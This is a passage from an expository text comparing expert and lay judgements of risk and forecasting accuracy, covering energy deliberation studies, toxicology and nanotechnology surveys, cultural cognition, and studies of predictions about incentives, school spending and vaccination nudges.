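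The Pittsburgh participants ranked nuclear power high, although laypeople in the psychometric studies had rated it as very dangerous. Those laypeople were judging how risky it was, while the Pittsburgh participants were choosing among ways to meet a target, each with its own drawbacks. A person can think nuclear power dangerous and still prefer it to the alternatives. The participants favoured a varied mix with nuclear power and carbon capture, similar to what many energy analysts were recommending at the time. But no expert panel did the same task, and participants had the materials before they gave their first ranking, so the results can't show how far the information moved them towards the experts.

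In 2014 the same researchers, with Fleishman now publishing as Lauren Mayer, replaced the paper exercise with a computer program that updated the cost, emissions and environmental effects as participants built their own electricity mix. Most again chose a varied mix that included efficiency, nuclear power, coal with carbon capture, natural gas and wind. The earlier result is therefore less likely to have depended on the particular seven combinations offered. The program still allowed only mixes that the researchers considered realistic and low in carbon, and the study again had no expert group for comparison.

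Swiss citizens made different choices when given similar kinds of information about their country's electricity supply. In a 2018 study by Sandra Volken, Georgios Xexakis and Evelina Trutnevyte, a panel of 46 people favoured domestic renewable sources, particularly hydropower and solar power, together with saving electricity. Switzerland has far more hydropower for its size than Pennsylvania, and its voters had approved a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017. So people given balanced facts about low-carbon electricity don't all reach the same answer.

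Whether the Swiss panel moved towards the experts depends on whether the experts' view is taken from published scenarios or from their stated opinions. In 2020, Xexakis, Trutnevyte and colleagues compared published computer scenarios for the Swiss electricity supply with the opinions of energy experts and the public. The scenarios differed from both, so a citizen who moved closer to the scenarios would have moved away from what the experts preferred.

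In "deliberative mapping", which the British researchers Jacquelin Burgess, Andy Stirling and colleagues described in 2007, specialists and citizens both do the whole job instead of dividing it. Each group chooses the criteria it thinks relevant, scores the same options on them and decides how much weight to give each criterion. Participants give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score, so the final ranking shows uncertainty as a range. The two groups also meet, and citizens can question the specialists. The first trial concerned the shortage of kidneys for transplant, and a later one radioactive waste.

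Rob Bellamy, Jason Chilvers and Naomi Vaughan used the method to compare ways of tackling climate change, including geoengineering, which means deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. They published the citizens' results in 2016. A small group of residents of Norfolk, in eastern England, and a separate group of specialists reached very similar conclusions: both rated geoengineering proposals below ways of cutting emissions. The researchers had set out to map differences of opinion, which makes the agreement more convincing. But the two exercises ran in parallel, so the agreement doesn't show that either group moved towards the other's view.

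### Who writes the summary sheets?

Rising agreement between informed laypeople and experts doesn't show whether the laypeople have understood the evidence or absorbed the assumptions of whoever prepared it. If the summary sheet for pandemic influenza had overstated its death toll tenfold, participants would probably have come to agree about influenza just as readily and reported learning just as much.

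Even an accurate sheet can steer its readers. Fischhoff gives the example of measuring deaths. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people aged about 80, each of whom loses nine years of life, and another kills 20 children, each of whom loses 70. The first is five times worse by number of deaths, but the second is worse by years of life lost, 1,400 to 900. Choosing between these measures means deciding whether a child's death counts for more, and participants who see only one measure may not notice that someone has already made that decision.

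Fischhoff and Willis, in *Adolescent Vulnerability*, accept that facts and values aren't as neatly separable as the division of labour implies. Scientists make value-laden assumptions when they set the terms of their research and when they interpret the results. Any formal procedure also favours people who are fluent in it. Fischhoff and Willis think much of the opposition to risk-based decisions comes from a fear that the process will not be as open as promised, and that a new set of technical specialists will take charge.

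The homeland-security sheets show how much discretion the writers can have. In *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, Lundberg and Willis (2015) drew on public data and more than 400 technical reports to describe the ten hazards on a standard set of attributes. For some hazards the estimates varied by several orders of magnitude, so choosing a "best" figure took considerable judgement. The researchers acknowledged that different assessments might produce a different ranking.

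Fear is hard to describe on a sheet. *Addressing Terror in Homeland Security Policy* (Lundberg, 2019) argues that comparisons undervalue terrorism if they leave out the terror it causes. The workshop sheets included average yearly psychological damage, but that may not capture what people object to in a deliberate attack. In a nationally representative survey, Americans valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster, even after the analysis allowed for their beliefs about the risks. The workshops' low ranking of terrorist attacks could therefore have corrected exaggerated fears, or it could have resulted from sheets that left out part of what people cared about.

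Informed people's judgements can change with the context too. In 2004, Claire Palmgren and colleagues, also at Carnegie Mellon, asked people mainly about storing carbon dioxide underground or in the ocean. Many had misgivings, partly because storage seemed to put the problem off. Six years later, Fleishman and colleagues presented coal with carbon capture as one of ten ways to meet a target, and participants ranked it near the top. Neither group was misinformed, and the later question is arguably more useful for a government that has to choose an option. But whoever decides which alternatives to show has considerable influence over the answer.

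Group discussion can steer people as well. In the homeland-security workshops, participants' final rankings followed the group's ranking more closely than their own initial one (regression coefficients of 0.66 and 0.36), and the earlier studies had similar results. Participants gave the sessions 5.2 out of 6 for considering different views and encouraging everyone to speak. This suggests there was little bullying, but people who have been gently led to a conclusion may also feel that they spoke freely.

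Some evidence counts against the strongest version of the objection. Participants kept part of their original ranking, they still disagreed about nuclear terrorism, and the Swiss and American panels chose different electricity mixes. In deliberative mapping, citizens chose their own criteria and still agreed with the specialists about geoengineering, so the organisers' choice of attributes can't explain that agreement, although the organisers had chosen much of the information.

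In 1993, Renn and colleagues offered a partial remedy, a procedure in which interest groups rather than experts choose the criteria. Experts then estimate how each option performs on those criteria, and randomly selected citizens weigh up the results. An industry lobby or an environmental group is likely to notice if the criteria cover the other's concerns but not its own. The Carnegie Mellon researchers Morgan, DeKay and Fischbeck (2000) proposed reporting more than the final ranking. They argue in *2000 Progress Report* that decision makers need a "thick description" of where participants agreed, where they disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble.

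They were also planning a more direct test. Some participants would see only a short verbal description of each risk, and others only a table of numbers for unnamed risks ("Risk A", "Risk B"). Others would get both, or the full sheets. If people rank an unnamed risk much lower than the same risk with its name attached, they are responding to something that the table leaves out, which could be a prejudice or a real concern. This kind of experiment can show how much the format affects rankings, but all the figures would still come from one team.

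For a disputed hazard, it would be more informative to have experts who disagree write separate sheets, and to give each sheet to a different panel. If the panels still produced similar rankings, the organisers would have less reason to worry that the experts were steering them. If the rankings differed, the organisers could trace the difference to particular figures and ask the experts why those figures were so far apart.

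## Why the two groups differ: knowledge, occupation, values and trust

Giving lay people the experts' figures will bring the two groups' judgements closer only if they disagree because lay people lack information. Researchers have also attributed the disagreement to experts' jobs, people's values and the public's distrust of whoever manages the hazard. Each explanation leads to predictions that researchers can test with surveys.

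| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Informing people narrows the gap, and experts mostly agree with each other |
| Occupation | Experts divide by employer or role |
| Values | Experts and laypeople both divide by worldview, such as how much they prize equality or individual freedom |
| Trust | People with more confidence in a hazard's managers see less risk, and the gap is widest where experts have much more confidence than the public |

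More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they are hard to tell apart because a nuclear engineer typically knows more about reactors than other people, earns a living from them and trusts the colleagues who run them. The most useful evidence comes from comparing experts with each other and from studying hazards that worry experts more than they worry the public.

### Toxicologists and animal tests

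Toxicologists, who study how substances harm living things, learn early that the harm depends on the dose. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, describes a 1992 comparison of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Fewer than half of the Portland residents, and fewer than a quarter of a national sample, recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports a Canadian follow-up with 150 toxicologists and 1,506 members of the public, in which 56% of the public but only 9% of the toxicologists thought natural chemicals less harmful than man-made ones.

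Mistakes like these fit the explanation that experts and lay people disagree because they differ in knowledge. Someone who thinks that any trace of a carcinogen will probably cause cancer has good reason to want every trace removed from their food, whatever the cost. But general education made little difference in the American study, where the answers of college-educated people were only slightly closer to the toxicologists' than other people's were.

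The toxicologists also disagreed with each other, which the knowledge explanation does not predict. Regulators rely heavily on tests in which scientists give large doses of a chemical to rats and mice. Sixty-six percent of the Canadian toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, but only 51% agreed that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in people. The public was more likely to agree with the statement about cancer (82%) than with the general one (60%).

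The toxicologists' two answers can be consistent. Suppose 10 chemicals out of 100 cause cancer in people, and the animal test flags all 10 but also 45 of the 90 harmless ones. Every chemical the test doesn't flag is harmless, but only 10 of the 55 it flags (18%) cause cancer in people. An expert who thinks the tests work roughly like this will trust a negative result and doubt a positive one. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey of 312 British toxicologists, 86% of whom thought animal studies overestimate human cancer risk because some of the effects occur only at high doses.

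Employers mattered too. The table shows the percentage of toxicologists in each kind of job who agreed with the statement about cancer.

| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Industry toxicologists were the most sceptical in all three countries. In Britain they were more inclined than academics to trust animal tests in general (52% against 37%), but less inclined to trust a test that had found cancer. This suggests that they doubted the method when its results could cost their employers money, but the British researchers warn that the groups also differed in other ways. Industry toxicologists had more experience of testing products, and only 23% of them were women, compared with 38% of the academics. Women in the survey rated nearly every hazard as riskier than men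 did.

Even if employers influence toxicologists, this explains only part of their disagreement with the public. In Canada, the two groups differed by 31 percentage points on the cancer statement. If every toxicologist had answered as the academics did, the gap would still have been 24 points.

The Canadian toxicologists also interpreted the same data differently from one another. The researchers showed them the results of four rat and mouse studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight toxicologists agreed with the official American review panel on all four. A citizen who asks what experts think may therefore get an answer that depends on which expert replies.

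### Who becomes a nuclear expert?

Specialists in nuclear waste see much less risk in it than the public does. Their knowledge of the waste may not account for the difference, since Sjöberg points out that knowledge explains very little of the variation in perceived risk within the general public. He suggests that some experts may have chosen their field partly because of an opinion they already held.

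Selection of this kind could produce a large gap without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that half of 1,000 students rate the risk of nuclear power at 70 out of 100 and the other half at 30. If 5 of the worried students and 45 of the relaxed ones become nuclear engineers, the engineers' average rating will be 34 and everyone else's about 51. To find out how much of the real gap arises this way, researchers would have to question students before their training and again years later, rather than survey only people who are already experts.

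In *Decidedly Different*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) put questions from a national survey to people attending a meeting of the American Nuclear Society. The questions covered the risks, costs and benefits of a repository for high-level nuclear waste, and trust in the programme's managers. The attendees and the public appeared to differ on most of them, and the images they associated with a repository had little in common. But the attendees differed from the public in knowledge, occupation, trust and choice of career all at once, so the study does not show which of these caused the wide gap in their answers.

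Comparing scientists with each other is more informative. In 1993 Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith published a survey of about 1,000 American scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their discipline, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal bodies or private laboratories, or as business consultants. The occupation explanation fits these results well, although scientists may also choose employers whose outlook they share.

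Technical information does not address the history behind the public's view of nuclear waste. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991) argue in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste* that the mishandling of waste at American nuclear-weapons plants helped create profound distrust. A citizen may accept what geologists say about the rock under a proposed repository and still doubt that the government will run the site competently. Slovic and his colleagues recommended postponing the permanent repository and keeping the waste in dry casks at the power plants, to allow time to settle the social and political problems.

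### Nanotechnology: scientists who worried more

In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) asked 375 laypeople and 46 experts about 20 uses of nanotechnology. The laypeople saw more risk, though both groups thought asbestos was much riskier. Trust was related to perceived risk in both groups, and confidence in government agencies was an important predictor of the experts' perceived risk. Siegrist told Nanowerk (2007) that the experts also trusted the agencies more than the public did, so this case fits the trust explanation well. He added that a substantial number of companies had no structured way of assessing the risks of their nanoparticles, which suggests that the public's caution was not unreasonable.

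*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers with 1,015 adults. The public worried more about loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots, while the scientists worried more about pollution and new health problems.

Neither occupation nor general attitude explains why these scientists worried more than the public about pollution and health, since they worked on nanotechnology and were more hopeful about its benefits. Knowledge can explain it, if it includes knowing what nobody has studied yet. In Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007), Scheufele said that the scientists were admitting that they did not know, rather than reporting problems. The public had heard little about the matter. In 2006, when an environmental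 group asked the EPA to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles, two retailers removed the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of such products, and hardly anyone noticed.

An Australian survey in 2013 seems to contradict the American one. Capon, Gillespie and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, found that 66% of the public thought manufactured nanomaterials were a risk to their health, compared with 27% of academics in the field. The wording may account for much of the difference between the surveys, because a scientist could answer yes to the American question and no to the Australian one. The American scientists were asked whether nanotechnology might lead to new health problems, while the Australians were asked whether nanomaterials were a risk to them personally, after considering the benefits.

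The more familiar Australians were with nanotechnology, the less risk they saw in it, although even the most familiar saw more than the specialists did. People who like a technology are probably more likely to read about it, so this pattern does not show that knowledge lowers perceived risk. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment on about 1,850 Americans, in which they gave a randomly chosen group a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible risks and benefits. Among those who read it, people who favoured equality and community were more worried than people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, though the two held similar views without it.

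Specialists' views of nanotechnology also vary with their jobs. In Beaudrie and colleagues' survey, 61% of scientists and engineers who develop nanomaterials thought that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks, compared with 44% of safety scientists and 28% of regulators. But 89% of the developers were men, against 60 to 65% of the other two groups, and most developers had trained in the physical sciences. Specialists' preferences about regulation and views on technological risk in general also helped to predict their ratings. The job itself may therefore have less influence than the raw percentages suggest.

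### Health risks in Canada

Most of these studies deal with one disputed technology, but *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada* (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012) covered 30 hazards, from smoking to unemployment. In 2004, 75 doctors and 50 toxicologists rated each hazard from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk), and the researchers compared their answers with a national survey. The public rated the hazards as riskier on average (3.02, against 2.68 for the experts), but the two groups ranked them similarly (rank correlation 0.74). The table shows some of the agreements and the largest exceptions.

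| Hazard | Public's rank (of 30) | Experts' rank (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette smoking | 1 | 1 |
| Obesity | 2 | 2 |
| Physical inactivity | 5 | 3 |
| Waiting lists for health care | 6 | 21 |
| Pesticides | 10 | 17 |
| Genetically modified foods | 19 | 29 |
| Natural health products | 30 | 9 |

The public ranked natural health products as the safest item on the list and ranked pesticides much higher for risk than the experts did. Greater anxiety alone does not explain this, since it should also have made the public more worried than the experts about herbal remedies. Both differences fit the belief that natural substances are safer than man-made ones, which most Canadians held in the earlier survey. For these hazards the gap probably reflects a specific belief about how chemicals cause harm, and well-educated people can hold that belief too. When Krewski and colleagues compared only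 people with at least some college education, the difference between the groups remained.

Doctors and toxicologists each tended to give lower risk ratings than the other group to the hazards closest to their own work. Toxicologists saw less risk in pesticides (2.14 against the doctors' 2.58) and genetically modified food, while doctors saw less in vaccines, X-rays, blood transfusions and waiting lists. This pattern fits Sjöberg's claim that experts play down the risks they are responsible for, but it fits the knowledge explanation equally well, because people also know most about their own work.

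Trust in government does not explain the gap in this survey. If it did, the group with more trust should have seen less risk, but the public trusted the government more than the experts did and still saw more risk. Among the public, 58% agreed that the government would regulate a really serious health problem, compared with 30% of the experts. The public was also more likely to believe that experts can estimate health risks accurately (74% against 62%). The comparison has weaknesses, since the public answered by telephone and the experts on paper, and the researchers enclosed the questionnaire in 1,500 doctors' newsletters but received only 75 replies. These problems could exaggerate a difference in trust, but they would have to be severe to reverse it.

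Trust may matter mainly when people know little about a hazard. In 2000 Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that people who trusted the authorities more saw less risk in hazards they knew little about, but not in those they knew well. That would explain why trust is important for nanotechnology and nuclear waste but not for smoking or obesity. Even then, people's view of a hazard may influence their trust, rather than the reverse. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon analysed British attitudes to genetically modified food in 2005 and concluded that trust in regulators was more a consequence of people's view of the food than a cause of it. Siegrist and colleagues suggested that the public would worry less about nanotechnology if it trusted government agencies more, but a correlation in a survey cannot establish that.

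Experts can also agree about the size of a risk and still differ about what makes it a problem. In 2005 a clerical error led to the withdrawal of more than 3,500 blood components in Ontario, although the danger to patients was minimal or nil. Eyles, Heddle and colleagues (2011), in *Do expert assessments converge?*, analysed interviews with 45 people, nearly all of them professionals such as doctors, laboratory staff, blood suppliers and hospital managers. All thought patient safety was important, but some discussed the withdrawal mainly in terms of patients and others mainly in terms of legal liability or precaution.

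Laypeople and experts can raise different concerns without either group making a factual mistake. In *Exploring the general public's and experts' risk and benefit perceptions*, Ho, Ou and Ong (2023) held discussions in Singapore about meat grown from animal cells. The study was small, with 29 members of the public and 11 scientists. Both groups named similar benefits and similar risks to the individual eater. When asked about risks to society, the public brought up religious and racial dietary customs, while the scientists brought up investors' losses if nobody bought the meat.

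### Worldviews and scientific knowledge

Kahan uses the term "cultural cognition" for the influence of people's social outlooks on their beliefs about risk. The Canadian toxicology survey offers some support for extending the idea to experts. Toxicologists who thought that people in authority tend to abuse their power gave higher risk ratings (a correlation of 0.25), as did those who thought that more equal treatment would solve social problems (0.20). Across the 26 statements analysed, the pattern of correlations among toxicologists closely resembled the pattern among the public.

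These correlations therefore support the values explanation, but they are too weak to account for the gap between the groups. Suppose toxicologists and the public differed in their attitude to equality by a full standard deviation, which would be a large difference. A correlation of 0.2 would then predict a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in perceived risk, while the gap in Krewski and colleagues' survey was about 0.8. One survey question is a crude measure of a worldview, so the real influence of values may be stronger, but it would have to be several times stronger to explain the whole gap.

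Kahan's best-known finding, reported with colleagues in 2012, comes from a study of 1,540 American adults who had taken a test of scientific knowledge and numerical skill. On average, people with higher scores were very slightly less concerned about climate change, which is evidence against the idea that ignorance explains lack of concern. Opinion was most polarised among those with the highest scores, because higher scores went with more concern among people who favoured equality and community and with less concern among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism.

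Kahan argued that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their own side. He and his colleagues tested this by giving 1,111 Americans a small table of invented results that was easy to misread. Some saw results on whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin-cream table correctly. They were much more likely to read the handgun table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and this difference was larger than among people with weak numerical skills.

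Later work has supported the survey pattern better than the explanation. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more polarised about climate change, human evolution and stem-cell research. They found little sign of this for genetically modified food or nanotechnology, so the effect seems to depend on whether a subject has become tied to political or religious identity. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the handgun experiment in 2021, as did Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand in 2023. Neither group found that people with better numerical skills were more biased.

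James Druckman and Mary McGrath suggested in 2019 that people on each side may be trying to get the facts right but relying on different sources. If you have learned to distrust the scientists who publish climate research, reading more about the subject may move you further from their conclusions even if you have no wish to defend your side. If so, values affect beliefs about risk partly through trust, and choosing a better messenger might achieve more than giving a clearer explanation.

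Professional training may protect experts from this kind of polarisation, though perhaps only within their own field. In 2016 Kahan and colleagues gave legal problems with politically charged details to about 250 American judges, and to lawyers, law students and members of the public. Members of the public answered in line with their worldviews, while judges with opposing worldviews mostly gave the same answers. But the judges were divided along much the same lines as everyone else on matters outside the law, such as climate change.

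### Where experts see less risk, and where they see more

The table groups the cases by how the experts' ratings compared with the public's. The conditions are tendencies, and some cases are exceptions. For example, radiation specialists work with radiation but rated medical X-rays as riskier than the public did.

| Experts' ratings | Typical conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the public's | Man-made substances in small doses; technologies and services that the experts work with or help to manage | Pesticides and waiting lists in Canada; nuclear waste; nanomaterials in Australia |
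| Higher than the public's | Everyday habits; products that people think of as natural; possible harms that specialists know nobody has studied enough | Smoking, inactivity and natural health products in Canada; pollution from nanotechnology in the United States |
| About the same | Familiar problems that are not the subject of a dispute over technology; hazards outside the experts' own responsibility | Flu epidemics, prescription drugs and unemployment in Canada; radon among Swedish nuclear-waste specialists |

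## Who is more accurate when the outcome is known

Researchers can test whether experts or laypeople are more accurate by running an experiment, withholding the results and asking both groups to predict them. This provides a known outcome to check the predictions against, which many disputed hazards lack. Most of these tests concern what people will do when someone pays, informs or reminds them, so they are better evidence about judgements of policies than about judgements of dangers.

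### Fifteen ways to motivate a worker

DellaVigna and Pope hired nearly 10,000 people online for a deliberately tedious job. Each worker pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for every pair. Each saw one of 18 offers, which differed only in one paragraph of the instructions. Some offers included a bonus for every 100 points, others included a donation to the Red Cross instead, and one included only a request to try as hard as possible. Average scores ranged from 1,521 points for workers with no incentive to 2,188 for those who would earn 80 cents by reaching 2,000 points.

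The researchers then showed five groups of forecasters the results for three of the offers and asked them to predict the average score for each of the other 15. The experts were 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists who study behaviour. The non-experts were 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 workers from the same online platform. The fifth group, 147 doctoral students in economics, fell between the experts and non-experts. The table shows how far the forecasts were from the actual scores and how well they ranked the offers.

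| Forecasters | Average error of individuals (points) | Error of the group's average forecast (points) | Rank correlation, individuals | Rank correlation, group's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 169 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Doctoral students | 171 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

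Academics predicted the scores more accurately than non-experts, though the undergraduates were not far behind. For individuals in every group, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the scores was roughly 0.4, and the differences between academics and non-experts on this measure were not statistically significant.

Averaging helped every group. The online workers' average forecast was the furthest from the actual scores, but it put the 15 offers almost perfectly in order. The online workers still did better on order when DellaVigna and Pope averaged random groups of 20 people (0.87, against 0.76 for the academics), so outnumbering the academics was not the only reason. An employer could have asked the online workers which offer would work best, but would have got a better estimate of how much work to expect from the academics, or from the undergraduates, whose average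 forecast was slightly closer still.

### How a crowd can get the order right and the numbers wrong

DellaVigna and Pope explain this pattern with a simple model. In its basic form, a person's forecast for one offer is

forecast = true result + offset + noise

The offset is how much too high or too low that person's forecasts generally are, and it is the same for every offer. It therefore changes the level of every forecast but not their order. The noise is different for each forecast and is as likely to be positive as negative. It can change both the levels and the order, but it tends to cancel out when many people's forecasts are averaged.

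The table gives an invented example with three workers who all have an offset of −200 points, and noise that happens to cancel exactly.

| | Offer A | Offer B | Offer C | Order, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True score* | *1,600* | *1,850* | *2,100* | *A, B, C* |
| Worker 1 | 1,600 | 1,550 | 1,800 | B, A, C |
| Worker 2 | 1,200 | 1,850 | 1,800 | A, C, B |
| Worker 3 | 1,400 | 1,550 | 2,100 | A, B, C |
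| Average of the three | 1,400 | 1,650 | 1,900 | A, B, C |

Two of the three workers get the order wrong, and the three workers' rank correlations average 0.67. Their average forecast orders the offers perfectly, for a correlation of 1. But it is 200 points too low for every offer, and the individual workers' average error was also 200 points, so averaging did not reduce the size of the error. Although three academics with the same noise and no offset would individually order the offers no better than the workers did, their average forecast would be exactly right for every offer.

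The real online workers expected too little effort. A quarter of them put the average score across the 15 offers at least 200 points too low, which hardly any academics did. The workers' errors varied, and some guessed too high, so averaging their forecasts reduced the error in the average score from 272 points to 147. Most of the remaining error was pessimism shared by the group.

The full model also has a term for an error that a whole group makes about one particular offer. Averaging can't remove this error either, and this error does affect the order of the offers. If the three academics all thought that offer B would do 300 points worse than it did, their average forecast would put B at 1,550, below A at 1,600.

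When DellaVigna and Pope fitted the model to the data, the academics had larger errors of this kind than the non-experts. Two offers account for over two-fifths of the squared rank differences between the academics' average forecast and the results. One, which paid a cent for every 1,000 points, came 11th of the 15, but the academics ranked it last. The other, which gave workers a 1% chance of earning $1 for every 100 points, came tenth, but the academics ranked it fifth. Behavioural economists know of findings that tiny payments can discourage people and that people give too much weight to small chances. The academics may have relied on these findings in a setting where they didn't hold, while the online workers had probably never heard of them.

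### School spending in Germany

Lay forecasters did less well in a study published in March 2026. Grewenig and colleagues asked 3,133 German adults whether the government should spend more on schools. They told one group that current spending was €7,300 per student a year, let another group click on a link to find this out, and gave a third group no information. They then described the experiment, including its exact wording, to economics professors and other members of the public, and asked both to predict what percentage of each group would favour higher spending.

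| Group in the experiment | Actual support | Professors' average prediction | Public's average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Told current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Offered a link to the figure | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The professors were closer in all three cases. They were also closer on the effect of telling people the figure, which reduced support by 18 percentage points. The professors had predicted a fall of 16 points and the public a fall of 6. The public was closer on the effect of the link, which reduced support by 5 points; it had predicted a fall of 7 points, and the professors 12. But the public wrongly expected the link to reduce support slightly more than the information itself would. Only 23% of the people who were offered the link clicked on it.

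In both the German and American studies, non-experts' estimates were too low and experts' were closer. The German public also got part of the order of the outcomes wrong, whereas the American online workers got it nearly right. But the German study provides very little evidence about order, because it has only three outcomes and the public's mistake was to predict 40% for one group and 41% for another. The American forecasters had also seen three actual results before they started, and although the online workers and students had no professional training, they were not a representative sample of the public.

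Still, the German results don't fit a constant offset very well, since the public's predictions were 30, 18 and 32 points too low. The public underestimated support for school spending in general and also didn't foresee how many people would change their minds once they knew the figure. When a policy works by changing what people know, lay forecasters may misjudge the order of the options as well as the size of their effects.

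Grewenig and colleagues tried to correct the underestimates by telling 1,019 other people that 78% of respondents to a similar survey in 2019 had favoured higher spending. This figure was close to the correct answer, but the average prediction for the uninformed group rose only from 47% to 53%. The other two predictions also rose by about 5 points each, so the hint reduced the underestimates slightly and left the differences between the groups nearly unchanged. A reward of one euro for an accurate prediction raised the estimates by only 2 or 3 points. People were about as accurate whether or not they first answered the school-spending question themselves.

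DellaVigna and Pope found similar results among their online workers. Those who could earn up to $5 for accuracy did no better than those who had only a small chance of a prize, and those who had tried the key-pressing job did no better than those who hadn't. So non-experts probably don't get the level wrong mainly because they lack effort or familiarity with the task.

How people think about the question may matter more. Most professors said they had used reasoning or knowledge, while about half of the German laypeople said they had followed their gut feeling. Laypeople who reported using reasoning or knowledge predicted 57% support in the uninformed group, compared with 44% for those who went by gut feeling. But people who reason about such a question may already know more. The 15 professors who said they had gone by gut feeling predicted 71%, slightly closer to the truth than the 66% predicted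 by colleagues who had reasoned.

### Reminders and free rides

Governments and companies often have to choose among several ways of persuading people to do something, such as getting vaccinated. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) recommends testing many of them at once on one large group of people. In two such trials, researchers also asked experts and laypeople which methods would work.

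*A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 sets of text messages encouraging Walmart's pharmacy customers to get a flu shot in the autumn of 2020. Some customers got a joke about the flu, some read that more Americans than ever were getting the shot, and others got no message. On average, the messages raised the vaccination rate by 2 percentage points. The most successful set was two texts sent three days apart, the second saying that a flu shot was "waiting for you". Neither the experts nor the laypeople who predicted the results expected this set to come first.

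This was a hard test, and we can learn little about either group from their failing it. Duckworth and Milkman explain that the organisers chose nine of more than 30 competing research designs, partly by forecasting how much difference each would make. The forecasters were therefore comparing messages that experts had already picked as promising. According to The Communication Initiative's *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies*, all 22 messages worked, and the best raised vaccination by 2.9 percentage points. With about 30,000 customers per message, luck alone could easily shift a measured rate by a quarter of a point, which might be enough to change which message came first.

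A later trial at another American pharmacy chain, CVS, is more informative because forecasters had to predict numbers. In November 2022, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues sent reminders about a COVID-19 booster to more than three million customers, as reported in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*. One of the eight versions offered a free return trip to the pharmacy with the ride-hailing company Lyft. About 5% of customers who received no message got the booster within a month. Knowing this, 163 behavioural scientists with doctorates and 199 laypeople predicted the booster rate for each version.

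| | Laypeople's typical forecast | Experts' typical forecast | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder with a free ride | 20.1 points | 6.6 points | 1.0 point |
| Reminder only (average of seven versions) | 12.2 points | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |

The free ride added nothing to a plain reminder, though both groups thought it would do best. The White House found the idea plausible enough to arrange free rides with Uber and Lyft in 2021, but nobody evaluated whether they worked. Everyone in the CVS trial had been vaccinated against COVID-19 before, so most could presumably already get to a pharmacy. Free rides might do more for people who had never had the vaccine.

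The experts' forecasts of the level were again much closer than lay people's, but they were still poor. A forecast that the messages would have no effect would have been closer than the typical expert's. Milkman and colleagues point out that reminders had increased vaccination by up to 4 percentage points in earlier trials, where many more people were getting vaccinated anyway. The experts seem to have known how much such messages usually help, without allowing enough for how few people wanted this booster.

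Neither group ranked the eight versions well. The correlation between forecasts and results was −0.01 for laypeople and 0.24 for experts. With so few versions, 0.24 could easily be due to chance, and the best and worst versions differed by only about a quarter of a point. The mistake both groups made about the ride is more informative than either correlation. If an official had consulted both groups before paying for the rides, their agreement would have made the plan look safer than it was.

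### A changing society and a new disease

The people who forecast these experiments knew almost everything about the conditions in advance. Forecasting society as a whole is harder because unexpected events can change the outcome.

In 2023, the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues published the results of two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast social trends in the United States. The teams received past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and predicted the monthly figures for the following year. In the first tournament, which began in spring 2020, the 86 teams were on average no more accurate than 802 members of the public. Nor did they beat simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the next year would look like the average of earlier ones.

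In a simpler test in the spring of 2020, Grossmann and other psychologists asked 717 scientists and 394 lay Americans whether various social and psychological measures would go up or down during the pandemic. The scientists did no better than chance on average, and no better than the laypeople. Psychologists were making many such predictions in the news at the time, often on subjects outside their own field.

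Experts did much better at forecasting the pandemic itself. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts in fields such as epidemiology and statistics, and 2,086 laypeople. Everyone estimated four quantities for the end of the year, including how many people in the country would have caught COVID-19 and how many would have died of it. For each quantity, they also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer.

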